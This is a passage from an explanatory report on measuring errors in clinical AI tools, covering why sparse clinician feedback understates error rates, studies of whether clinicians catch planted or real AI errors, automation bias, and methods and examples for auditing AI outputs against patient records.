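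Those six tasks had between two and 13 users each. Suppose each user had a 20% chance of seeing and remembering a critical error during the week. The chance that no user would report one is then 64% for translation, which had two users, and 21% for simplifying reports for patients, which had seven. It falls to about 5% only for language correction, which had 13.

The comparison between tasks is weak for the same reason. Three of the 16 radiologists who used the model to draft conclusions reported critical errors, and none of the 13 who used it to correct language did. If both tasks were equally risky, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The result also depends on the radiologists' memories, since no independent experts checked the outputs.

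Two of the Bonn tasks, converting free-text CT reports into a fixed structure and assigning diagnosis codes, resemble clinical information extraction. One of five users reported a critical error in the first task, and one of nine did in the second. These numbers are too small to estimate an error rate, but they give no reason to assume that extraction is one of the apparently safe tasks.

**Even very heavy use may reveal little about missed findings.** Noora Health, a non-profit, runs a WhatsApp service in India that answers medical questions, mostly about mothers and newborn babies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts symptoms and details such as the stage of pregnancy from each message. Fixed rules then determine whether the message is an emergency. Nurses can mark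 a false alarm or a missed emergency.

The system went live in June 2026 and has since processed 152,421 messages. It flagged 28,535 as emergencies, and nurses marked 17.8% of these flags as false alarms. The nurses did not report more missed emergencies than they had with the previous system.

When the researchers tested the system on messages that clinicians had labelled, it missed 28 of 147 emergencies, a sensitivity of 81%. If it performed equally well in daily use, and if the nurses were right about the false alarms, it found about 23,500 real emergencies and missed about 5,500. The number of reports can therefore stay steady while the system misses thousands of emergencies.

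The comparison with the previous system supports the same conclusion. The old system had a sensitivity of 57% in the same test. If the new system's improvement carried over to daily use, missed emergencies should have fallen by more than half, and reliable reporting should have shown a clear drop. Jagga and colleagues report only that there was no increase.

But the test messages were not typical. The new system flagged about 45% of them but only 19% of messages in daily use, so the real number of missed emergencies could be well below 5,500. Clinicians judged 38% of the flags in the test to be wrong, about twice the share that nurses judged wrong. The nurses may have let some false alarms pass, or the test may have contained more borderline cases. Jagga and colleagues call the nurses' corrections a noisy signal and plan to have the corrections checked for accuracy.

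### Asking for feedback

Clinicians comment more when someone asks them to. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes a pilot at a 24-bed Stanford unit, where 11 physicians received an AI-drafted summary of each patient's hospital stay by email every morning. The researchers asked the physicians to report inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions, and received feedback on summaries for 100 of 384 discharges.

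Another Stanford pilot tested a tool that summarises hospital patients' charts. Liang, Colston and colleagues collected written comments from 26 physicians, nurses and case managers over two months (*An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice*). The table compares these two pilots with the tools whose users commented unprompted.

| Deployment | How feedback arrived | Outputs with feedback |
|---|---|---|
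| UCSF scribe | Volunteered comments | 467 of 50,123 (0.9%) |
| Brussels assistant, routine use | Volunteered ratings | 190 on about 20,000 answers (0.9%) |
| Stanford chart summaries | Comments collected in a pilot | 124 of 783 (16%) |
| Stanford discharge summaries | Researchers asked for feedback | 100 of 384 discharges (26%) |

These deployments differ in more than whether clinicians were asked for feedback. Both Stanford pilots were short and involved few people, who may have been unusually interested in the tools. The Brussels pilot also had a higher feedback rate than routine use, even though the rating buttons were the same. The table is good evidence that feedback rates vary enormously, but it does not isolate the effect of asking for feedback.

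Another advantage of asking clinicians is that they also describe outputs with nothing wrong. Physicians in the discharge pilot rated 88 of the 100 summaries as having no potential for harm. They found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. Since one summary could have more than one of these problems, between 25 and 47 of the 100 contained a reported error. At UCSF, the equivalent figure was 390 in 50,123. The tools and tasks differ, but a gap this wide is a reason not to treat the UCSF figure as an error rate.

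The 100 summaries were still not a fair sample of all the drafts. Physicians gave feedback on 40% of the summaries they used but only 7% of those they did not. If they rejected some drafts because of errors, the worst drafts were the least likely to receive feedback. A hospital can reduce this bias by choosing outputs at random and following up until it has an answer for nearly all of them.

Even a clinician's careful feedback may need a second opinion. One physician rated a summary as likely to cause moderate harm because it described a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but omitted that the patient had already finished the treatment course. The oral drug was meant to prevent infection from an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers decided that the summary posed no risk.

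General surveys reach more people than a feedback button, but their answers are not linked to individual outputs. UCSF also sent an open-ended survey to all its scribe users. Dai and colleagues analysed 428 responses from 279 physicians, about five times as many physicians as had commented in the app. Only 50 of the 279 used the Abridge scribe, so the two groups are not directly comparable. The survey revealed incorrect vaccination records, which do not appear in the descriptions of the eight comment groups. It could not show how many notes had this problem, because the physicians were describing their general experience.

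### What comments are good for

A single comment can reveal a kind of error and sometimes its cause. A physician in Brussels wrote that the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not pathology reports. The researchers traced a missing pathology result to reports that the hospital's software had not indexed correctly. A fault like that could affect every patient with a pathology report, so the hospital had good reason to fix it before finding out how many answers were wrong.

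Comments can also show that a system retrieves the right facts and then misuses them. Another Brussels physician went letter by letter through an answer about a bleeding-risk score. The assistant had found the patient's data but misinterpreted several parts of the score. A comment this detailed could become a known-answer test for every later version.

Hospitals can use software to sort comments, but people still need to read them. In the first round of grouping at UCSF, the software left 148 comments ungrouped, although they clearly included safety problems. Liang and colleagues used a language model to divide 124 sets of comments into 331 points, which they then sorted under 44 labels, some of which turned out to be duplicates. The exercise still revealed a weakness in how the tool handled time, which a hospital could then audit.

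Comments are a poor basis for comparing specialties. Sleep medicine produced 17% of the safety comments at UCSF, but Dai and colleagues think that this group mainly reflects one sleep specialist who commented often. When they kept at most ten comments from each physician, the group still had 13 comments, so at least two physicians must have contributed. The problems were real, but another specialty could have more of them and no physicians who report them.

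A fair comparison between specialties, hospitals, products or software versions would need the number of notes for each and an equally thorough check of a sample from each.

### When few complaints are evidence of quality

Some managers may object that this is too pessimistic. Physicians at UCSF chose to use the scribe for an average of more than 100 consultations each, and in Brussels, over half of the users returned at least once a week. If the tools constantly made serious errors, surely many of these people would complain or give up.

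Continued use suggests that a tool is worth having, but a tool can be worth having despite frequent errors if correcting a draft is easier than writing from scratch. Some UCSF physicians who were still using their scribe wrote in the survey that its notes needed extensive editing. At the Stanford unit, physicians used 57% of the discharge summaries, although a quarter of the summaries that received feedback had omissions.

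A user's silence is stronger evidence that a scribe is accurate when she is more likely to report errors. Suppose a physician notices and reports 90% of errors. The chance that she sends no reports about 100 notes is 1% if 5% of the notes are faulty and 91% if 0.1% are, so her silence would be strong evidence that the scribe is accurate. If she reports only 1% of errors, those chances are 95% and 99.9%, so her silence would be very weak evidence.

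Most UCSF physicians were probably closer to the second case. If comments had been spread evenly over users and notes, physicians would have averaged about one comment each, and roughly 170 of the 470 would have written none by chance, but 415 wrote none. Some may have used the scribe only a few times, but the gap is so large that many probably just did not comment.

Corrections are a little more informative than complaints, but they can mislead in the same way. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* compared AI-drafted and physician-written summaries for 100 hospital admissions. Physicians who revised the summaries changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text, and the study concluded that the AI summaries were of higher quality. But Becker's Hospital Review reports in *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation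 bias’* that senior doctors who reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. The AI drafts may have needed less rewriting because they were better organised or more fluent.

A lack of reports is stronger evidence that an error is rare when users can hardly miss the error and have a reason to report it. One Brussels user complained that the assistant had answered in Spanish, and another that it had not answered after three minutes. If thousands of people use a tool and none reports either problem, both are probably rare. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that omissions, such as a missing course of chemotherapy, are rare.

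It also helps to know that the same people are still reporting. If the UCSF sleep specialist often complains about the missing phone number, then stops after the company changes the software but continues to comment on other problems, that is good evidence that the change worked.

Users of extracted data rarely meet these conditions because they seldom see the source text. Years without complaints about a cancer registry are therefore weak evidence that its entries are correct.

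## Whether clinicians notice the errors

Clinicians can report only the errors they notice. Researchers have tested whether clinicians notice errors mainly by planting them in AI-drafted replies to patients and in radiology reports rather than in extracted tables, so the results apply only partly to extraction systems.

### Errors planted in replies to patients

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the exercise. Each physician read 18 messages from fictitious patients, with an AI-drafted reply to each, and could edit the draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained significant errors:

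- a misspelled drug name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- advice about a stomach bug for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Medical Economics reports that 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed two-thirds of the errors and only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

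The sample was small. If 14 of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 48% to 85%. The study also treated an error as noticed only if the physician corrected it, so a physician who saw the misspelled drug name but left it because it seemed harmless would count as having missed it.

Extraction errors may be harder to notice than these. The physician could tell that the reply was wrong from medical knowledge and the child's symptoms, which were in the message being answered, but a registry entry with a wrong N0 contains nothing to show that it is wrong.

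### Reviewers who know they are looking for errors

Specialists do much better when finding errors is their whole task. *RadMatch* (2026), a study of ways to score radiology reports, planted up to seven errors in each report. Two radiologists from a group of four read each report without knowing how many errors it contained.

| Errors planted in a report | Errors logged per reading |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
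| 1–2 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 | 2.7 |
| 5–7 | 4.2 |

These averages suggest that the radiologists found most of the planted errors, although some of the errors they logged may not have been the planted ones. They rarely raised false alarms, logging only three errors in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors.

Reviewers can miss many of a summary's omissions even when asked to look for them. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked three clinicians to compare AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays with the source text and highlight important content that was missing. The omissions were the model's own, not planted. Without help, the clinicians found 50.4% of them and took an average of 11.4 minutes per review.

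A language model had supplied the list of omissions for that study, and when two clinicians labelled some of the same documents, they sometimes disagreed about which omissions mattered. Some of the half counted as missed may therefore reflect differences of opinion. Even so, a clinician who glances at a summary between patients is unlikely to do better than one who spends 11 minutes looking for gaps.

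### Are omissions harder to notice than false statements?

A missing fact leaves no entry to check. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and other health care, concludes from simulation studies that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

The Biro experiment does not show this difference. Its physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Five to seven physicians caught each error, so detection of the two kinds can hardly have differed much in this sample. But there were only four errors, and both omissions were failures to recognise an emergency that the patient's message described. A physician might notice such an omission far more easily than a missing tumour stage, which nothing on the screen would prompt her to look for.

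The *RadMatch* radiologists logged far more invented findings (57% of all errors) than omissions (9%), but those shares depend partly on which errors the researchers planted. It is still unclear whether clinicians overlook omissions more often than invented findings in extracted data. A hospital should measure the two kinds of error separately, especially because machine reviewers are much worse at finding omissions.

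### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Simulations cannot show what clinicians do with real patients. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in daily use at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinicians wrote a note and clicked a button to get advice from GPT-4o on diagnosis, tests and treatment. Physicians reviewed 1,469 encounters from July to September 2024, using the clinician's first note, the advice and the final note.

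| Finding | Encounters |
|---|---|
| No change to the note because of the advice | 917 (62%) |
| Minor change | 358 (24%) |
| Major change | 194 (13%) |
| Advice included a harmful recommendation | 115 (7.8%) |
| Harmful recommendation fully adopted | 25 |
| Harmful recommendation partly adopted | 42 |
| Harmful recommendation not followed | 48 |

In 67 of the 115 encounters with harmful advice (58%), the final note reflected at least some of that advice. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients.

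By contrast, the advice removed or reduced a risk in only 118 of the 547 encounters (22%) where the clinician's first note contained one. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice. However, inertia may partly explain the difference. The researchers re-examined the cases with major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the first note. A clinician could "adopt" that advice by leaving the note unchanged, but had to change it to benefit from good advice.

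Many of the major cases were also matters of judgement, and one reviewer contributed 10 of the 37, so the 58% is a rough estimate of how often harmful advice remains in the record.

Treatment advice also differs greatly from an extracted fact. The tool's closest equivalent to an extraction error was misreading the clinician's abbreviations, such as taking "FGC" to mean female genital circumcision instead of "fair general condition". Reviewers found hallucinations of all kinds in 50 encounters, but the adoption figures cover only harmful recommendations, not misreadings.

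### What an unedited output proves

The 62% of notes in Kenya that were unchanged were the clinicians' own, not AI drafts they had accepted. Some clinicians may have read the advice and disagreed, while others may have had nothing to add or never read it, and the final notes look the same in all three cases.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) reports on a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. Of the 960 notes with editing data, physicians signed 143 (14.9%) exactly as the software wrote them. The median share of words changed was 9.0%, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

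Most of those 143 notes probably needed no important correction. Physicians evaluated 356 notes from the pilot and judged 94.7% free of significant errors. If the unedited notes were equally accurate, about eight of them contained a significant error. There is no way to tell which eight from the editing data, and the true number could be higher because the physicians may have missed some errors.

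Clinicians can edit an output and still miss an error in it. In the Biro experiment, 13 to 15 physicians missed each error, but only 7 to 9 sent the draft unedited. So 4 to 8 physicians must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in.

Edit logs are much more useful when someone has independently established that a draft was wrong. A hospital that has kept both the draft and the signed note can then see whether the error survived, but it cannot be sure why. A physician may remove an error by chance while rewriting a paragraph, or leave one because she thinks it trivial. The time between opening and signing can help a little, since a clinician who signs a two-page summary three seconds after opening it has not read it.

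### Automation bias and falling vigilance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, distinguishes it from automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system, especially one that is usually right. If errors are rare, clinicians may check less carefully and miss the few that occur.

Neither problem is specific to language models. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed both problems to how people divide their attention. A clinician with several tasks gives less attention to the one the software seems to be handling.

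*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
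|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was incorrect. The gap in accuracy between correct and incorrect suggestions does not measure automation bias alone, because correct suggestions also helped the radiologists with cases they might otherwise have got wrong.

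A pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found a smaller effect. Experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw AI advice and could revise their estimates. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above or below 25%. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

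Training physicians in AI may not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* set out to compare physicians who received flawed advice with physicians who received error-free advice. A newsletter by Patel, apparently about the same trial, reports a difference of 14 percentage points in diagnostic accuracy, even though the physicians had trained in AI and could ignore the advice. The newsletter is weak evidence for the exact figure.

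Studies differ on whether clinicians absorb what a model gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by physicians who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But a few wrong facts could enter the notes without changing their general character.

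The evidence for declining vigilance is less direct. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians relaxed because most of the drafts were sound, but every physician saw the same four errors in 18 drafts. Dratsch and colleagues gave everyone ten correct suggestions first. To isolate the effect of rarity, an experiment would have to show some clinicians many errors and others few.

If vigilance does decline, counting corrections can overstate how much a system has improved. Suppose an early version makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and clinicians catch half of them. A later version makes 20 errors in 1,000, but clinicians catch only a fifth. Corrections fall by 92%, from 50 to 4, while errors fall by 80%. The later version is safer, with 16 uncaught errors instead of 50, but each error is more likely to go uncaught.

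### Citations, confidence marks and forced checks

Many tools link each statement to the passage it came from. These inline citations should make checking faster, but clinicians won't necessarily check more often or catch more errors.

The nearest experimental evidence is a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026). Systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect. Citations may work better for extraction because, unlike explanations, readers can compare them directly with the extracted facts.

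Readers would miss some errors even if they opened every link. In the invented pathology report, the citation for N0 would lead to the sentence that gives the stage as N0. The correction is in the addendum further down, so the reader would see an exact match and might feel more confident in the wrong stage. An omitted fact has no citation to check. Citations are probably most useful against invented facts, since the software would have no genuine passage to link to.

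Confidence marks direct attention to particular outputs. Sheikh and Alizai describe a randomised trial of these marks in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Clinical Trials Finder's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* explains the design, which combines information about the model's baseline accuracy with a colour for its confidence in each case. The colours can help only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If the model reported N0 with high confidence, the colour would be green even if N0 were wrong, and this might discourage the reader from checking it.

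Bedi and colleagues tested a different kind of mark, using software that highlights summary sentences that may be unsupported and source sentences that the summary may have wrongly left out. The three clinicians themselves found 60.3% of omissions with the highlights and 50.4% without them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Reviews took no longer with the highlights. Either the clinician or the software identified 79.0% of omissions, but this figure includes omissions that the software highlighted even if the clinician did not act on them.

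It is less clear that the flags improved the final summaries. Editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the flags, according to an automated check, and clinicians corrected unsupported sentences at similar rates whether or not the software had flagged them. The flags can also create a lot of reading, because on long documents the software had to highlight 62% to 72% of the source sentences to meet its target for missed omissions.

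A forced check requires the clinician to do something before accepting an output, such as opening the source or entering her own value. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* had to make an initial estimate, which may have kept them from following some of the wrong advice. Because all of them did this, the experiment can't measure how much it helped. Entering every value first would also take up most of the time that extraction saves, so a hospital might require it only for a few fields, such as cancer stage or drug dose. Requiring a click on "I have checked this" takes much less time, but a clinician can click without checking.

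### Measuring detection in one hospital

A hospital can run its own planted-error test on copies of records in a separate system. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, a tutorial on testing tools for patient messages, recommends an isolated environment because early testing in live records can threaten patient safety and data integrity.

Planting errors in live charts would be unsafe even if the hospital planned to correct them within the hour. An oncologist could read a false N0 and decide against chemotherapy, or another program could copy it into a referral letter. Correcting the chart would not undo the decision or correct the letter.

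For the test, staff prepare correct outputs from a set of records, then add errors to copies of some of them. Each clinician should receive a random mixture of correct and flawed versions and do a normal task with them, such as preparing for a clinic. She should know that she is taking part in a test of the tool, but not how many errors the outputs contain or where they are. The software records her corrections and whether she opened the source. Her edits to the correct versions show how often she changes facts that were right.

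Convincing omissions can be hard to plant. When Fox and colleagues built flawed notes to test machine reviewers, only 71 of their 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed their checks. Most failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. Clinicians should also agree beforehand on how serious each error is. The *RadMatch* researchers meant all their planted errors to be clinically significant, but the radiologists rated as insignificant 71% of the invented findings they logged.

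Suppose 30 clinicians each review 40 outputs, two of which contain an error. Together they have 60 chances to catch an error. If they catch 24, the detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 53%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because a careful clinician is likely to catch both errors and a hurried one is likely to miss both. Estimating separate rates for omissions and commission errors would require more reviews.

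Planting errors in 5% of outputs may make clinicians more alert than they would be if only 1% were wrong. But at 1%, the hospital would need 6,000 reviews instead of 1,200 to include 60 planted errors. A practical compromise is to give two groups of clinicians different error rates and see whether the group with fewer errors detects a smaller share of them.

Clinicians may catch more or fewer errors in the test than they would in the clinic. They may read more carefully when they know they are being observed, and nobody interrupts them. But they have never met the patients, so they cannot recognise a wrong fact from memory, and they know a mistake will hurt no one. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* illustrates the difference with live pilots of AI-drafted replies, in which clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did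 use. Many of Biro's physicians, by contrast, sent faulty drafts unchanged.

The hospital can compare the test result with routine work without planting errors in live charts. It keeps the system's original outputs, has reviewers check a random sample against the source records, and counts how many of the errors they find had been corrected by clinicians. If clinicians caught 40% of errors in the test but corrected only 10% in routine use, relying on the test result would underestimate how many errors go unnoticed.

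## Audits of system output against the patient record

An audit can find errors that clinicians haven't noticed, but its result depends heavily on how the hospital carries it out. A shortcut in the method can make a system look much better than it is, and two careful teams can get very different error rates from the same outputs if they disagree about what counts as an error.

### Choosing the unit and listing the outputs

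For pathology reports, the hospital first decides whether to count errors by field, by report or by patient. Suppose a system fills six fields for each of 100 reports and gets 12 of the 600 fields wrong, an error rate of 2%. The share of reports with an error could be as low as 2%, if two reports are wrong in every field, or as high as 12%, if every error is in a different report. A statistician who uses only the N stage needs the error rate for that field, while a clinic that reads all six fields needs the rate for reports.

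Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, tested a language model that looked for medication problems in the records of 277 patients. The model and an expert clinician agreed on whether there was a problem in 95.7% of patients, but the model's output was fully correct, including every problem and the remedy, in only 46.9%.

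Staff then list every output from the period, such as all the reports processed in March. They should build the list from the log of documents the system received. Software like CIDER skips a document after repeated format failures, so a list taken from the finished table would leave those patients out. The list must also include empty fields and patients the system did not flag, or the audit will miss most omissions.

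The list should show which software version produced each output, although suppliers do not always make this possible. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial AI scribes but had no version number for any of them, so they could record only the dates of the notes.

Next, staff draw a random sample from the list. Reviewers should not replace a difficult record with an easier one. Normand and colleagues selected 300 patients but excluded 23 because of problems with their data. Some exclusions are unavoidable, but the hospital should report them, since records that an expert cannot judge may also be the ones the software gets wrong.

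### Reading the source before the output

For each sampled report, the reviewer reads the whole text and enters her own value for every field before the screen shows the system's values. If she saw the system's N0 first, she might look for a sentence that confirmed it, find one in the body of the report and stop before reading the addendum.

In the NHS medication study, the clinician reviewed each patient with the model's output on view, which Normand and colleagues acknowledge probably inflated agreement. They estimated the effect by running the model ten more times on each patient. The model repeated its original result in 96.4% of runs for patients it had flagged, but in only 62.9% for patients it had cleared. From these figures, they calculated that the model's inconsistency should have limited its agreement with the clinician to about 87.8%.

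A clinician who judged the patients independently should agree no more with the run on the screen than with any other run of the same model. The observed agreement was 7.9 percentage points higher than the calculated limit, which suggests that the output influenced the clinician's verdicts. This estimate is rough because nobody reviewed the same patients without seeing the output.

The clinician found no problems in any of the 59 patients the model had cleared, which gives a sensitivity of 100%. This is the study's most impressive result but also its most doubtful, because when the model was rerun on patients it had first cleared, it flagged them more than a third of the time.

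The size of this effect may not carry over to extraction, because the study was retrospective and used coded data without free text, and because recording a tumour stage requires less judgement than a decision about medication. Normand and colleagues chose this design because they had little time and few clinicians had access to the data, and it allowed one person to review 277 complicated patients. Reading the source first should take less time in an extraction audit, where the reviewer only has to fill in a short form. A hospital that still lacks the staff time to do this for every record could do it for a random half of the sample and compare the error rates of the two halves.

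Reviewers also need to see the complete source and the complete output. In one check for the scribe audit, a physician was asked to judge ten supposed omissions, but eight of the items showed only part of the note. The physician, who could not tell whether the missing fact appeared elsewhere, declined to judge two of the ten.

Reviewers who see only suspected errors may also accept whatever they are shown. Two clinicians together judged 46 suspected errors for Fox and colleagues and rejected one. Either nearly all the errors were real or the clinicians tended to agree with the suggestion, and the test could not distinguish these explanations because it included no items known to be correct. A hospital audit should include correct outputs and hide from reviewers which product or version produced each one.

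### Second reviewers and severity

A single reviewer's mistakes become part of the result. If she overlooks the addendum and enters N0, as the system did, the audit counts the field as correct. A second reviewer working separately may catch the mistake.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 450 notes that a language model had written from transcripts of mock consultations. They recruited 50 doctors and had two of them check each sentence of a note for support in the transcript, and each sentence of the transcript for relevant facts missing from the note. A senior clinician with over 20 years' experience settled disagreements.

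The doctors marked 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) as hallucinations and 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as omissions, or nearly four omitted sentences per note. The notes came from experiments with different instructions to the model, some of which worked badly, so these are not error rates for a finished product. Fox and colleagues describe the work as vendor-affiliated.

Hospitals should keep both reviewers' original answers, because disagreements show where the review standard is unclear. How often the reviewers agree is a poor measure of reliability when errors are rare. Two reviewers who each marked a random 2% of fields as wrong would agree on about 96% of all fields. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is 0 when reviewers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The two AI models that judged suspected errors in the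 scribe audit agreed on 86.2% of them, but their kappa was only 0.44.

Clinicians can disagree just as much. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a similar scale.

After deciding that an output is wrong, reviewers grade how serious the error is. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. By this definition, 44% of the hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of the omissions. But omissions were so much more common that there were 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations. A hospital that reported only the percentages could easily focus on hallucinations, even though omissions accounted for more of the major errors.

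Severity grades vary with the grader. Two clinicians used the same written definitions to regrade different samples of errors from the scribe audit. One disagreed with the original grade in four of 20 cases, choosing a higher grade each time. The other disagreed in three of 12, choosing a lower grade each time. A hospital should therefore not draw strong conclusions from a change in the share of serious errors if the graders have also changed.

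### An audit of extracted dementia scores

*Dementia-R1* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of three scores that a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, extracted from clinical notes at Asan Medical Center in South Korea. The scores were the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a cognitive test marked out of 30, and two dementia staging scales, the Global Deterioration Scale (GDS) and the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR). They became training data for a second model that predicts dementia, so the audit checked a research pipeline rather than a system that a hospital was using for care or for a registry.

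In the first round, a clinician checked all three scores in 200 randomly chosen notes and found nine errors in 600 scores, or 1.5%. The researchers then extended the audit to 600 notes but checked only one score in each, so the total was still 600 scores.

| Score | Slots checked | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMSE | 200 | 6 | 3.0% |
| GDS | 200 | 4 | 2.0% |
| CDR | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Total | 600 | 11 | 1.83% |

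The 95% confidence interval for the total is about 1.0% to 3.3%. Taking the slots from more notes made the second round slightly more informative, because one badly laid-out note can cause errors in all three of its scores. But the second round does not directly measure how many notes contain an error. If no note had more than one wrong score, about 5.5% of notes would contain an error, three times the error rate per score.

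Four of the 11 errors were scores that the model missed, four were values it took from the wrong scale, and three were values it generated when the note contained only the name of the test. One note from the first round described a patient producing eight words in 30 seconds, and the model recorded an MMSE of 30, the highest possible score. In another, it gave a score the date of a later blood test.

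Some of the errors that Kim and colleagues call random may well be systematic. "GDS" can also stand for the Geriatric Depression Scale, and the model sometimes confused the two scales. It could repeat that error wherever doctors use the abbreviation for the depression scale, so a clinic for older people with depression might have a much higher error rate than the audit found.

The rate also depends on how many slots were correctly empty, since staff recorded scores only at visits where they did the tests. If 400 of the 600 slots had no score to find, the four missed scores would be 2% of the scores in the notes but only 0.7% of all slots. An audit should therefore report the error rate separately for fields that have an answer in the source and fields that do not.

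An error rate of 1.83% was harmless for training the second model. When the researchers deliberately corrupted 70% of the scores in a test of the training process, the model's predictions were almost as accurate as before. This does not show that the same error rate would be safe in a clinic that used the extracted scores to decide on a patient's treatment.

### A census of errors by three AI scribes

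The audit by Fox and colleagues is much larger. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and obtained 565 notes. One scribe wrote two versions of nearly every note. Of the consultations, 57 were conversations between British clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated American consultations, and 40 were written by the researchers. None involved live patients.

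AI models did nearly all the reviewing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched each note 12 times, 11 times for particular kinds of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then read the full note and transcript for each candidate and tried to refute it. A third model decided when they disagreed. The models upheld 618 candidates, and 177 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) had at least one upheld error.

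Many of the 618 are duplicates, because different searches often found the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors. The five largest groups make up more than half of the 618.

| Group | Upheld errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | The note gave half the paracetamol dose that the clinician had specified |
| Name or sex of the patient | 93 | The name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
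| Diagnosis left out | 53 | The clinician suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained no diagnosis |
| Invented dates | 44 | "Yesterday" became a calendar date |
| Examinations that never happened | 42 | The note of a telephone consultation described a rash as an examination finding |

Some of these errors would be rarer in a hospital. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply the name and sex, and they calculated "yesterday" from the day the researchers replayed the recording. Without the errors in names, sex and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

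The overall rate also depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for the British recordings and below 20% for the consultations the researchers wrote. The three products had rates of 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%, but Fox and colleagues warn against ranking them, partly because the first received a transcript while the others worked from audio.

The true number of errors could be higher, because nobody checked the 7,780 candidates that the first model rated unimportant, and some errors may never have become candidates. The 618 are less likely to include many false errors, because a physician on the research team confirmed 20 of 21 chosen at random, and an independent clinician confirmed all of another 12. But clinicians checked only these 33 and may have been inclined to agree.

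Fox and colleagues carried out the study at Composo. They build commercial tools for evaluating AI, so they could benefit if buyers decide that scribes need more checking. They did not use their commercial products in the measurements, and they have published their instructions, model versions and findings. They have not named the scribes or released the notes, so outsiders cannot reproduce the rates for individual products.

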